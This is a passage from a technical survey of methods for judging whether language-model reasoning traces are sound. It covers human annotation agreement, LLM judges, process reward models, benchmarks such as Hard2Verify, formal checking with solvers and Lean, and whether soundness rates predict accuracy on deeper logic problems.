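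Two annotators also classified the style of 34 traces from each version of Qwen3-30B as formal, everyday, mixed or undetermined. Their agreement was very low, with a kappa of 0.29 for the reasoning version and 0.15 for the other, and most disagreements were between "formal" and "mixed". These values are not comparable with those in the table of studies above, because they measure agreement on style, not soundness. The "everyday" label is based on the research literature and on annotators trained in logic, and Ozeki and colleagues leave open how well it matches the judgments of ordinary people.

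### Practices that help

Ozeki and colleagues' annotators also noted whether each trace contained explicit logical expressions, appeals to everyday interpretation or statements of uncertainty. When the researchers rebuilt the style labels from these simpler observations, kappa rose from 0.29 to 0.48 for the reasoning model, but only from 0.15 to 0.19 for the other model. The annotators had mostly seen the same features in the reasoning model's traces but differed in how they turned them into a style label. Narrow questions about what a trace contains can therefore produce more agreement than one overall verdict, if the trace is explicit enough.

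REVEAL split the judging of logic and facts into separate tasks, often done by different people, because the two questions interfere with each other. Annotators who judged logic had to assume that all the stated facts were true. For example, one answer gives Texas a population of 39.53 million and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the comparison counts as logically correct. In the other task, annotators checked the facts against Wikipedia.

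Chu and colleagues had annotators judge the steps and alignment of a trace before seeing any answer. The interface then revealed the model's answer for the judgment of closure, and finally the reference answer. This order prevents a correct answer from making the steps look better than they are. Annotators were not told which model had written a response, and none saw two responses to the same question.

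Pilots show which labels are worth collecting. Yeadon and colleagues originally also asked annotators to rate coherence and identify the type of error. But 92% of the coherence ratings had the same value, and 75% of the error labels fell into two categories. They dropped both questions and kept the two that had reached usable agreement.

None of these studies compared soundness labels with and without a given practice, so the case for these practices rests mostly on common sense. They also do not guarantee high agreement. Jacovi and colleagues ran three pilot rounds, trained and selected their annotators, and required a written reason for every label, but alpha was still below 0.5.

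### What adjudication can hide

Most studies resolve disagreements by asking another person to decide. This gives every trace a single label but makes the results depend on how strict that person is. For example, before adjudication in Chu and colleagues' study, the two annotators agreed that about 69% of the traces were locally sound and about 20% were locally unsound, and they disagreed on the remaining 10%. Depending on how those disagreements were resolved, the soundness rate could have been anywhere between 69% and 80%.

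The final rate was 79.3%, so the adjudicator sided with the more lenient annotator in nearly every dispute, unless they overturned many verdicts on which both annotators had agreed. On alignment, by contrast, almost all of the 76 disputed responses ended up as failures. These decisions may all have been right, but the alpha of 0.73 measures the annotators' agreement before adjudication. It doesn't show whether a second adjudicator would have reached the same final rate.

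In Yeadon and colleagues' main study, the lead author decided 42 of the 237 labels. These covered 16 of the 24 traces with a right answer and a reasoning error, the group of greatest interest, but only 26 of the other 213. The lead author could not see the source of each proposed label, which guarded against favoring one side, but the decisions still depended on the author's own reading of the rules. Two physicists seldom labeled the same trace, so the only measure of agreement between people comes from the 18 pilot solutions.

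If an answer contained a step on which fewer than three of the five annotators agreed, Jacovi and colleagues left the dispute unresolved and moved the whole answer to a separate collection, which holds 18% of the answers. They published all five labels and the written reasons for each, so other researchers can study the doubtful cases. Their own tests of programs that check reasoning use only the other 82%, so the scores measure how well the programs do on cases that people found relatively clear.

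## Can software judge soundness in place of people?

Labeling traces by hand is slow. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Hard2Verify* over 500 hours of expert work on 200 solutions, so a study of thousands of traces needs software. Software can already do part of the job. The best language models score in the mid-80s out of 100 when they judge the steps of olympiad solutions, but they are worse at finding the first wrong step and miss many errors in traces that reach the right answer. Programs that check formal logic do not make such mistakes, but they work on formulas, so a language model usually has to translate the trace first.

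### LLM judges and process reward models

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to assess another model's output, for example by listing the wrong steps in a trace. A process reward model is a language model trained further to score each step, and a threshold turns each score into a verdict. Researchers use both to guide training and to choose among candidate solutions.

Pandit and colleagues point out that process reward models do not quite measure soundness, because the score reflects whether a step could still lead to a correct final answer. A false step can sometimes lead to one, like the misquoted premise in the trace about Pip the wren.

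Two rates describe how well a judge matches human labels. Let p be the share of correct steps that it passes and c the share of wrong steps that it catches. Then

balanced accuracy = (p + c) / 2

balanced F1 = 2pc / (p + c).

A judge that passes every step has p = 1 and c = 0, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5 and its balanced F1 is 0. Its raw agreement would still be high whenever most steps are correct, even though it catches no errors.

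### ARES: judging each claim only against accepted claims

A judge that reads a whole trace at once may accept a late step because it follows from an earlier false one. You and colleagues designed ARES to prevent this. It uses an entailment model, which estimates how probable it is that a set of claims entails another claim, and it works through the trace in order:

1. Start with the claims that the problem gives.
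2. Ask the entailment model how probable it is that the claims kept so far entail the next claim, and record the number.
3. Keep that claim with the same probability, and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to the end of the trace.
5. Run the whole procedure many times and average the recorded numbers for each claim.

The claim's score is the average, and a score below a chosen threshold marks an error. Because the choice in step 3 is random, a doubtful claim serves as a premise in only some runs, and the share of runs is proportional to how well supported the claim is.

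In the earlier story, Sarah puts on her running shoes and stretches by the sidewalk as the sun is setting. This example adds the premise that everyone training for a marathon has a coach. A model then writes the three claims in the table. The 0.85 comes from You et al., who used it to illustrate entailment, and the other probabilities are invented.

| Claim | Probability from the entailment model | Exact score |
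|---|---|---|
| 1. Sarah is going for an evening run. | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2. Sarah is training for a marathon. | 0.10 if claim 1 was kept, 0 if not | 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.085 |
| 3. Sarah has a coach. | 1 if claim 2 was kept, 0 if not | 0.085 × 1 = 0.085 |

Claim 3 follows from claim 2, so a judge that took all earlier claims as premises would score it 1. ARES scores it 0.085 because only about one run in twelve includes claim 2 as a premise.

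ARES estimates these scores by sampling, and You and colleagues prove how many runs it needs. For a trace with m derived claims, if the number of runs N satisfies

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²),

then with probability at least 1 − δ every estimated score is within ε of its exact value. For the three claims about Sarah, 205 runs are enough to bring all the estimates within 0.1 with 90% probability. Ten claims need 265 runs. In practice the cost is lower, because many runs ask the entailment model the same question and ARES can reuse the answer.

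The guarantee covers only the sampling error. If the entailment model wrongly gives claim 2 a probability of 1, more runs will only produce a more precise estimate of the wrong score. You et al. acknowledge that ARES can improve only on entailment models that already judge entailment correctly. With the small model Qwen3-4B, which too often accepted the next claim, ARES was the best method on only one of four datasets.

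ARES has its clearest advantage on traces built to contain inherited errors. Each test chain used made-up rules and lacked one rule it needed, so every later step rested on a false step. On chains of up to 50 steps, ARES with GPT-4o-mini kept an average F1 score of at least 0.89, while the other methods fell to between 0.3 and 0.4. On PRMBench, a set of mathematical solutions, it scored 0.64, the same as an ordinary LLM judge. On DeltaBench, which contains long traces from reasoning models, it scored 0.71 against the judge's 0.38, but treating all the earlier claims as premises scored 0.70. According to the ARES paper, inherited errors are less common in these two datasets, and annotators did not always label them.

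### Benchmarks for finding wrong steps

ProcessBench and PRMBench were the standard tests of step judges in 2025. ProcessBench tests whether a judge can find the first wrong step in a solution. Its problems range from school arithmetic to olympiad level, and most have a single short answer. PRMBench used a language model to insert errors into correct solutions. Inserted errors are easy to label, but they may not resemble the ones that models make on their own.

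Hard2Verify contains natural errors in harder material. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 attempt recent olympiad problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. Experts then labeled all 1,860 steps, marking a step as wrong if it was false, lacked adequate justification or depended on an earlier mistake. The table gives balanced F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for some of the 29 judges tested.

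| Judge | Labeling every step | Naming the first wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 2.5 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, had scored 78.3 at naming the first wrong step on ProcessBench. Llama-3.3-70B's score fell even further, from 58.0 to 2.5. Weaker judges did badly mainly because they accepted almost everything. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general identity but proved it for only one input. The expert marked the step as wrong, but the open model Seed-OSS-36B passed it without mentioning the gap.

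The prompt also affects how well models find errors. Pandit and colleagues compared asking directly for the first wrong step with asking models to judge every step and taking the first one marked wrong. Judging every step raised Gemini's score from 52.5 to 62.8 and GPT-5's from 69.7 to 75.7, but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6. They suggest that labeling every step makes a model read more closely, which helps only if it can judge the steps well.

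Newer models have almost solved the easier part of ProcessBench. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, tested on 200 of the benchmark's school and high-school problems, found the exact first error in 85 of 100 flawed solutions and accepted 97 of 100 error-free ones, a balanced F1 of about 91. However, the study gave the model a reference solution and the correct answer, so the result may not carry over to judging without them.

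Progress on Hard2Verify is less clear. GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, about the same as GPT-5, when Wang and colleagues repeated the step-labeling test with the original prompt. The remaining disagreements may partly reflect uncertain labels, since human annotators also disagree about such steps. *LeanPRM* (2026) still uses ProcessBench, PRMBench and Hard2Verify, and adds a stricter measure on its own data, the share of proofs in which the judge labels every step correctly.

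Other 2026 benchmarks use LLM judges on research-level proofs in theoretical computer science. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), three separate runs of GPT-5.5 are given only the problem and the proof, and a proof is accepted if at least two runs pass it. One of the benchmark's authors read ten accepted proofs and found them all correct. That is encouraging, but with a sample of ten, up to about 26% of accepted proofs could still be wrong, and all ten came from one system.

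A model is a poor judge of its own work. *TCS-BENCH* (2026) reports that when a different model critiqued the proofs, a correct proof got a better score than an incorrect one about 85 to 90% of the time. But when Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted one of its own proofs, its repeated verdicts were unanimous in 93.4% of cases, so asking it again added little. On Hard2Verify, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models.

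High scores on ordinary solutions can also overstate how well a judge handles unusual ones. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested models on step-by-step solutions of linear equations, whose correct labels are known exactly. Models that did well on standard solutions often failed on valid but unconventional ones, especially when they had to name the first invalid step. This is a serious bias in soundness rates, because a model that reasons in an unfamiliar way could get a lower rate without making more mistakes.

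### Combining several judges

Wang and colleagues' system, Reasoning Jury, which found the defects in the AIME traces discussed earlier, combines several judges in two phases. First, each juror reads the problem and the numbered trace alone. It lists the defects it finds, with the step numbers, a severity and a quotation as evidence. A further model, the moderator, then produces a single verdict in one of two ways:

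- In consolidation, the moderator reads the problem, the trace and all the lists, then checks, merges and completes them.
- In deliberation, the moderator sees only the discussion. It decides which juror speaks next and what that juror should address, and it stops when nobody has anything new to add. A defect stays in the verdict if a majority of jurors endorsed it or nobody contested it.

Wang and colleagues use a moderator to decide which juror speaks in a deliberation. They hide the problem and the trace from the moderator so that it cannot act as an extra juror. They did not test whether this makes the verdict fairer.

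On Hard2Verify, a jury of three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 82.3 after deliberating, 13 points above the best of the three alone. Claude Opus 4.6, as a single judge with the same prompt, scored 73.7 and cost about six times as much as the jury. Only GPT-5.4 scored higher than the jury, at 83.9. A large gain didn't require mixing different models, but the strength of the models mattered, as three copies of the weaker Qwen3.6-27B scored only 72.5.

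Most of the gain comes from pooling the errors that jurors find. When Wang and colleagues counted a step as wrong if any juror flagged it, this did nearly as well as deliberation, and better for two of the six juries. A majority vote was 9 to 26 points worse than deliberation, because jurors seldom flag exactly the same step and the vote discards errors that only one of them noticed. Pandit and colleagues had similarly found that taking the majority of up to 16 quick verdicts from gpt-oss-20B barely helped, while letting the model reason for longer raised its score from 59.7 to 70.9.

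These scores measure whether a jury finds the right steps, not whether its explanations are correct. One experiment by Wang and colleagues gives indirect evidence about the explanations. They returned 877 flagged AIME traces to Nemotron, the model that had written them, and asked it to solve the problems again. Nemotron got 71.2% right when it was given only the numbers of the flagged steps, and 76.2% when it was also given a description and severity for each defect, so the descriptions held some useful information.

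Agreement between judges does not guarantee accuracy, and some judges do not agree reliably. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) reports that pairs of open-weight models auditing the same proofs agreed barely more often than chance would predict.

### What happens when the judge knows the answer

Benchmarks come with answer keys, so a judge can be shown the correct answer. Yeadon and colleagues tested the effect of this by having eight models judge the 237 physics traces twice, once without the answer and once with an answer labelled in the prompt as known to be correct. The prompt also included a warning that a correct answer does not imply sound reasoning. The table compares the average results with those of a trivial program that flags every trace with a wrong final answer and no others.

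| | Without the answer | With the correct answer | Answer-only program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.796 | 0.888 |
| Errors caught when the final answer is right | 52% | 44% | 0% |
| First false step named correctly | 26% | 38% | 0% |

The judges did much better overall when given the correct answer because they caught 30 percentage points more of the errors in traces with wrong answers. In those traces, comparing the two answers is enough to show that something is wrong. There was no evidence of improvement in the 24 traces that reached the right answer despite an error, where the share caught changed by −8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −20 to +3. (The 52% and 44% in the table are calculated from Yeadon and colleagues' results for each type of error.) The answer-only program, which ignores the reasoning, has the highest balanced accuracy of all.

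Those 24 traces matter most for measuring how often right answers rest on unsound reasoning, and false alarms make that even harder to measure. Without the answer, the average judge passed 65.5% of clean traces. On the 154 traces with right answers, it would catch about 12 of the 24 flawed ones and wrongly flag about 45 of the 130 clean ones. A researcher who relied on it would report that 37% of right answers had unsound reasoning, when the figure from Yeadon and colleagues' labels is 16%.

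The averages hide large differences between judges, and the choice of judge mattered more than access to the answer. Without the answer, Claude Fable 5 had a balanced accuracy of 0.844 and passed 96% of clean traces, so it would raise only about five false alarms in the same 130. DeepSeek-V4-Flash caught 97% of the errors, more than any other judge, but it flagged almost everything, and its balanced accuracy was 0.525.

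Giving software judges a wrong reference answer is worse than giving them none. They tend to pass flawed traces that agree with the wrong answer and to flag nonexistent errors in sound traces that contradict it.

Yeadon and colleagues therefore recommend testing judges without the answer, reporting results separately for traces with right and wrong answers, and scoring whether the judge finds the error. Locating the error is hard, and even people often disagree about where it is, but this test distinguishes judges that follow the argument from judges that only guess that something is wrong with it. When the judges knew the answer, they placed 35% of their flags after the true first error, compared with 21% when they didn't, possibly because they worked backwards from the conclusion.

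A judge that checks steps one at a time, in order, can also flag an error too late. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) notes that a plausible false step may look suspicious only once its consequences appear. The judge may then accept the false step and reject a later one where the error shows.

### Translating a trace into logic

Formal checkers replace the judge's opinion with a proof. Sadeddine and Suchanek (2025) compared both approaches in *Verifying the Steps of Deductive Reasoning Chains*, using 1,409 reasoning chains with 5,194 steps in total. Some chains came from language models, and others were correct proofs to which the researchers had added errors. They labeled whether each step followed from the premises it cited, and whether those premises were grounded in the problem or in earlier conclusions.

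The table shows how well methods judge validity on one of the harder parts of the benchmark, 653 steps that LLaMA-2-70B wrote for problems with varied, natural wording. About half of these steps are valid. Precision is the share of accepted steps that are valid, and recall is the share of valid steps that the method accepts.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every step if the final answer is right | 0.53 | 0.55 |
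| Ask LLaMA-3-8B whether the premises entail the conclusion | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| LINC: LLaMA-3-8B translates the step, a theorem prover checks it | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| VANESSA with LLaMA-3-8B | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| VANESSA with exact word matching | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| Saparov and He's parser | 0.84 | 0.06 |

The first row is no better than guessing, so a right answer is almost no evidence that a particular step is valid. The language model on its own accepted nearly all the valid steps but also many invalid ones. The logic-based methods accepted fewer invalid steps but rejected many valid ones because they could not interpret the sentences. Saparov and He's program, which works very well on the simple grammar it was built for, accepted only 6% of the valid steps here. The language models in this comparison are small and old, and current ones would probably do better as judges and translators.

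Sadeddine and Suchanek's VANESSA is a compromise. It uses grammatical patterns to split sentences at words such as "and", "if" and "every", and leaves the simple statements between them unchanged. A language model then decides whether one simple statement entails another, and a logic program carries out the remaining inference. The program's rules prevent it from deriving arbitrary conclusions from a contradiction, a problem that also affects hard soundness. When Sadeddine and Suchanek replaced the logic program with a conventional solver, precision fell from 0.74 to 0.56.

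The language model is still the least reliable part of VANESSA. The system accepted the argument that all professional tennis players are athletes, Djokovic is an athlete, and therefore Djokovic is a professional tennis player. The error came from the language model, not the logic program. The model had classified "Djokovic is an athlete" as entailing "Djokovic is a professional tennis player", probably because it had learned that he is one.

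### FoVer and VeriCoT

Pei, Du and Jin (2025), in *FoVer*, have a language model do the entire translation. It reads a piece of reasoning and writes a short Python program that states the premises and the conclusion as logical formulas. The program then calls Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together. As in the knights-and-knaves check described earlier, FoVer adds the opposite of the conclusion to the premises, and it also tests the conclusion itself. For premises P and a conclusion Q:

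- If P and "not Q" cannot both be true, the conclusion follows.
- If P and Q cannot both be true, the premises contradict the conclusion.
- If both combinations are possible, the premises leave the question open.

Before either test, FoVer checks that the premises are consistent with each other.

FoVer does very well when the language is simple. On ProofWriter, a set of computer-generated logic problems, GPT-4o matched the answer key 95.5% of the time with FoVer and 43.5% when it reasoned in words. When a translation ran but the result disagreed with the key, the question was always one labeled undecidable in the key that Z3 had decided. Pei and colleagues checked such cases by hand and found that the key was wrong.

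Results on real traces are mixed. Pei and colleagues tested FoVer on traces from REVEAL, the dataset labeled by Jacovi and colleagues. On factual questions from MuSiQue, FoVer raised GPT-4o's agreement with the human labels from 55.0% to 74.2%. On StrategyQA, whose questions are vaguer, it lowered agreement from 79.2% to 59.2%. One StrategyQA trace involved the phrase "longer than every number discovered in Pi", which is hard to turn into a formula because its meaning is unclear. Only 72% of the StrategyQA translations ran, and Pei and colleagues counted the rest as failures.

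VeriCoT checks a trace one step at a time. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, illustrate it with a question about whether Charlie, born in 2005 and living with his parent Bob, qualifies for a benefit in 2023:

1. The trace states Charlie's year of birth and that he lives with Bob. A language model finds both facts in the question, and VeriCoT adds them as premises.
2. The trace states that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. This does not follow from the facts so far, so the model supplies a commonsense premise, that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. With that premise, Z3 confirms the step.
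3. The trace states that children aged 18 or under who live with a parent qualify. The source document sets the limit at under 21, which entails the narrower rule.
4. The trace concludes that Charlie qualifies, which now follows.

If step 2 had stated that Charlie was at most 15, VeriCoT would have rejected it. A step can fail because it contradicts what VeriCoT has already established, because the model finds no premises to support it, or because the model cannot translate it.

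VeriCoT adds missing premises, which makes it more useful for ordinary text but lowers the standard for soundness. The remark "Wrens build nests", which fails hard soundness in the trace about Pip, would probably pass as common knowledge. Another language model checks whether the added premises are acceptable. In a set of tax-law questions, it approved 84% of the commonsense premises, leaving about one in six in doubt.

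VeriCoT approved only 45% of traces on ProofWriter, 25% on biomedical questions and 15% on the tax-law questions. Approved traces had the right answer more often than traces overall, by 94% to 76% on ProofWriter, 84% to 81% on the biomedical questions and 87% to 80% on the tax-law questions. These figures measure whether approval predicts right answers, not how often the approved reasoning was sound.

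### The solver checks the translation, not the sentence

Both systems can give a wrong verdict even when the solver works correctly, because the language model can mistranslate a sentence in a way that no solver can detect. Suppose a trace about Pip contains the sentence "Only wrens are songbirds", which the premises do not support. If the model translates it as "every wren is a songbird", the formula matches premise 2 and Z3 accepts it. Conversely, if the model translates "white or black, but not both" as an ordinary "or", Z3 will reject the valid step from "white" to "not black". Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT can prove that the formulas follow from the premises it found, but not that the formulas match the trace or that those premises are true.

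Having the model write its reasoning in a fixed format can avoid the need for translation. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that first trains a model on examples that make claims in a set order, so that a simple program can extract and check each claim. Further training then rewards correct claims. Each subject, such as chess, needs its own format, and the method cannot check traces that other models have already written.

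Software can also check only the parts of a trace that are already formal, such as its equations. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) tried this on school mathematics and found that 67.1% of failed traces contained no false equation. A model can misread a question or choose the wrong plan and then calculate correctly. The equation checker flagged traces with a wrong plan less often than it flagged correct traces.

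### What a Lean proof certifies

Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which the theorem and its proof are written as code. A small program called the kernel checks every inference, so a proof that passes has no gaps. A reader still has to make sure that the formal statement means what it should, but no longer needs to check the proof.

This settles whether the result is true but not whether the model's own trace was sound, as the first marble problem shows. In Lean, the three premises and the conclusion "if there is a white marble, there is a gray marble" form a short theorem, and the kernel will accept a complete proof of it. The two chains we saw earlier, one sound and one with two dropped negations, both reach this conclusion, so the same proof confirms both answers. To test the second chain, someone would have to formalize its individual steps. The first step, that a white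 marble implies a black one, cannot be proved from the premises.

The same distinction applies whenever a system turns a model's answer into a tidier argument and checks that instead. Gupta and colleagues studied one such system, which uses LLM judges rather than Lean. It rewrites an answer as a series of typed steps, and the judges either certify the result or decline to. On AIME 2025, certified answers matched the answer key 46 percentage points more often than answers produced without certification, but the system answered only 21% of attempts. Many failures were unrelated to the original reasoning. In a sample of 88 completed problems, 52 ended because the system had built an invalid proof that never reached a judge. Even the certified arguments were doubtful, since other language models accepted only 61 to 68% of them, although 87.6% had an answer that matched the key.

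*LeanPRM* combines the two approaches by using Lean to help train a model that judges proofs in ordinary language. Such a model can assess a trace without translating it into code, but its judgments are still predictions and have to be tested against human labels.

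## Do soundness rates predict performance on harder deductive problems?

There is no good evidence yet that soundness rates predict performance on harder deductive problems. Nobody has directly tested whether a model whose steps are usually sound copes better with longer problems, and the nearest tests give mixed results. In one, a small model wrote valid traces for 99% of the longest problems it had trained on, but for only 42% of problems that needed eight more operations.

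### The argument from compounding errors

The argument that soundness rates predict performance on harder problems rests on the same arithmetic that makes long traces less likely to be sound. If each step is sound with probability p, errors are independent and the model never repairs them, a trace of n steps is sound with probability pⁿ. At 20 steps, raising p from 0.95 to 0.99 increases that probability from 36% to 82%. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the same formula as (1 − ε)ᴺ, where ε is the chance of an error at each of N steps, and adds the assumption that the final answer is right if and only if every step is right. Yann LeCun made a well-known version of the argument in 2023, with tokens in place of steps, as *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) recounts.

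The formula also gives the longest task that a model can complete with a chosen success rate s:

H = ln s / ln p.

For a success rate of 50%, the task length H is about 14 steps if the step accuracy p is 0.95, 69 if p is 0.99 and 693 if p is 0.999. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that small gains in step accuracy, which look unimpressive on short tasks, can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete.

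If the assumptions held, a model's soundness rate on short problems would be enough to predict its rate on long ones. A rate of S on n-step problems would mean a rate of S^(m/n) on m-step problems. For example, rates of 90% and 80% at five steps would fall to 66% and 41% at 20 steps.

### Where the assumptions fail

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* assumes constant step accuracy to derive the formula, but reports that real models' step accuracy varies in long tasks and that the models sometimes correct their own mistakes.

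Error rates also differ between problems. Suppose a model never makes a mistake on half of its problems and has a 10% chance of error at each step on the other half. Its average step accuracy is 95%, so the formula predicts that 36% of its 20-step traces will be sound. The true figure is 56%, because all of the traces on the first half are sound and about 12% of those on the other half are.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* objects to the independent-error model on different grounds. It argues that if errors compounded uniformly, sampling several traces would produce several failures, and taking the most common answer would not improve accuracy as much as it does. This objection is less convincing because independent errors would tend to produce many different wrong answers, so the right answer could still be the most common even if most traces failed.

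Models can also recover from errors. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, examined traces from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They calculated a recovery rate, the share of traces with at least one detected failure that still ended in the right answer. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, the rate was 40.8% for reasoning models and 17.8% for comparable models without reasoning training. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning, reasoning models had the lower rate, 11.1% compared with 24.5%.

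These rates probably overstate how often models repair their mistakes. The list of failures includes the "lucky guess", which Nyandwi and colleagues define as a correct answer with wrong reasoning, so every trace with that label counts as a recovery. The LLM judge that labeled the traces also had access to the correct answer.

How much an error lowers accuracy depends on its type and where it occurs. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) planted mistakes in solutions to school maths problems. A wrong number reduced accuracy by about 60% whether it was in step 2, 3 or 4, while a wrong operator in the last of four steps reduced it by 81%. The paper concludes that later steps can sometimes compensate for early errors.

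Even a perfect forecast of soundness would not be a forecast of accuracy. If S is the soundness rate, a the share of sound traces that end in the right answer, and g the share of unsound traces that do, then

accuracy = S × a + (1 − S) × g.

In a true-or-false task, accuracy might be 1 when the trace is sound (a) and 0.5 when it is unsound (g). Soundness rates of 82% and 36% would then give accuracies of 91% and 68%, halving the gap between the models from 46 points to 23. Harder problems may also require better planning, which the formula leaves out. The best model Saparov and He tested failed mostly by choosing valid steps that did not lead toward the goal.

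### How accuracy falls as proofs get deeper

Recent models still have trouble with deep proofs, even when each inference is easy. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) tested eight reasoning models on programs in Prolog, a language built from facts and rules. For example, a rule might be that p(X, Y) is true if q(Y, X) and s(X) are both true. The model has to decide whether the program proves a given statement. There are 200 questions at each even-numbered depth from 0 to 22, and the statement is provable in half of them.

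All eight models were almost perfect at shallow depths, but most were near chance beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5 did best, with high accuracy up to depth 16 and 67% at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with it until depth 12, then fell sharply and ended near chance. Accuracy on the easiest problems was therefore almost useless for predicting which models would fail on deeper ones. Soundness rates on easy problems could help if they differed between models that all get the answers right, but Al-Negheimish and colleagues did not measure soundness at shallow depths.

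The n in pⁿ is the total number of steps in a proof, not its depth. Each rule can have several conditions, each with its own rules, so a proof branches and the number of steps grows much faster than the depth. In their results, the median problem has 133 tokens at depth 0 and 62,000 at depth 22.

Al-Negheimish and colleagues separated depth from length by asking four open models questions of different depths about the same programs, which had a median length of 2,604 tokens. Average accuracy fell from 85.5% at depth 0, where the model only has to look up a fact, to 68.3% at depth 10. The same models had scored 99.1% at depth 0 with short programs. Longer programs and deeper questions therefore both caused errors, and a model that reasons soundly from five sentences may still fail to find the right premise in a text of thousands of tokens.

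At depth 22, many of the right answers had poor support. GPT-5.5 correctly answered "unprovable" 84 times, but only 34 of those responses named the one necessary fact that each unprovable question lacks. Another 21 wrongly described provable facts as missing, 15 gave a vague or incomplete argument, and 14 gave no reasoning. An LLM classified the responses using OpenAI's summaries of GPT-5.5's reasoning, because the full traces are private.

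DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose traces are open, answered "unprovable" to nearly every question. It was right on 91 of the 100 unprovable questions but wrong on 97 of the 100 provable ones. It identified the missing fact in only 11% of the traces behind its correct "unprovable" answers.

### Soundness and depth in FineLogic

The marble puzzles only weakly suggest a link between soundness and performance. Soundness rates distinguished five models that accuracy did not, but Mondorf and Plank did not then test the models on harder marble problems. In their later knights-and-knaves test, most models scored near chance, so there was little variation in performance to predict.

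FineLogic allows a more direct comparison. Zhou and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on logic problems with solutions in four styles:

- Natural language: the whole solution is in English.
- Structured symbols: the solution defines symbols, translates the facts into formulas and then reasons with the formulas.
- Filtered symbols: the same, but with only the facts that the proof needs.
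- Direct symbols: the facts appear as formulas without definitions.

The training problems from FLD, a computer-generated set of logic problems, needed up to 15 steps, and the test problems up to 19. The table compares accuracy on short and long FLD problems with the share of each model's traces in which every step was valid.

| Model and training style | All steps valid | Accuracy, 0–3 steps | Accuracy, 16–19 steps |
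|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, natural language | 40.9% | 89.5% | 46.0% |
| Llama, structured symbols | 35.0% | 88.5% | 58.5% |
| Llama, direct symbols | 33.7% | 81.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama, filtered symbols | 21.8% | 72.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen, structured symbols | 35.3% | 74.5% | 34.0% |
| Qwen, natural language | 27.6% | 93.5% | 52.5% |
| Qwen, direct symbols | 19.7% | 82.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen, filtered symbols | 16.7% | 68.0% | 45.0% |

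Neither model was most accurate on the longest problems when using its soundest style. Llama did best on them with filtered symbols, its least sound style, and Qwen did worst with structured symbols, its soundest. Across all eight rows, the correlation between soundness and accuracy at 16–19 steps is −0.16. Accuracy on the shortest problems was no better a predictor, with a correlation of 0.14. With only eight rows, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

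DeepSeek-R1 is an even clearer exception. When it was shown worked examples, every step was valid in only 13.1% of its traces, but it answered 71.0% of the longest problems correctly, more than any of the fine-tuned models.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that natural-language training generalizes best, while symbolic training produces cleaner steps. Natural language gave each model its best overall accuracy on FLD (67.5% for Llama and 71.0% for Qwen), but Llama did better with filtered or structured symbols on problems of eight or more steps. Llama's steps were cleaner with structured symbols, where every step applied a single rule in 24.7% of traces, compared with 13.0% with natural language. But single-rule steps did not guarantee accuracy on long problems, since Llama's direct-symbol version had the highest share of such traces (25.1%) and the worst accuracy on the longest problems.

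This is weak evidence against a link, because FineLogic was not designed to test one. It gives one soundness rate per model, with no separate rate for easy problems. GPT-4.1-mini judged the steps and was right on over 98% of a sample of 200, but a judge with 98% accuracy per step would still make at least one mistake on about a quarter of 15-step traces. The training styles also produce traces of different lengths, which makes their soundness rates hard to compare.

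### How iGSM traces are checked

Puduppully and colleagues avoid unreliable judges by using iGSM, which generated the manatee problem described earlier. Ye and colleagues created iGSM to study whether small models learn to reason.

In the manatee problem, each manatee has 18 ilea, each salt marsh has three more manatees than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a marsh has manatees. The question asks for the number of organs in a marsh. All arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning that only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The correct trace has five steps:

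1. Ilea per manatee: 18.
2. Manatees per marsh: 3 + 18 = 21.
3. Glands per manatee: 21.
4. Organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 39, which becomes 16.
5. Organs per marsh: 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14.

The problem also mentions walruses, which the solution does not need. Its difficulty is the number of operations needed to solve it, which is five here, including steps that only copy a value or state a constant.

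The checking program first parses the trace. It then tests whether the trace defines every name before using it, whether each step uses exactly the quantities it should, whether the arithmetic is right, and whether the trace ends with the quantity in the question. A valid trace passes all these tests. The program separately compares the final answer with the correct one.

Puduppully and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations. They tested them on problems of up to 23 operations, with 4,096 test problems at each of the main difficulty levels. They trained the main model, which they call "clean", only on correct traces with no unnecessary steps.

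### What happened on harder iGSM problems

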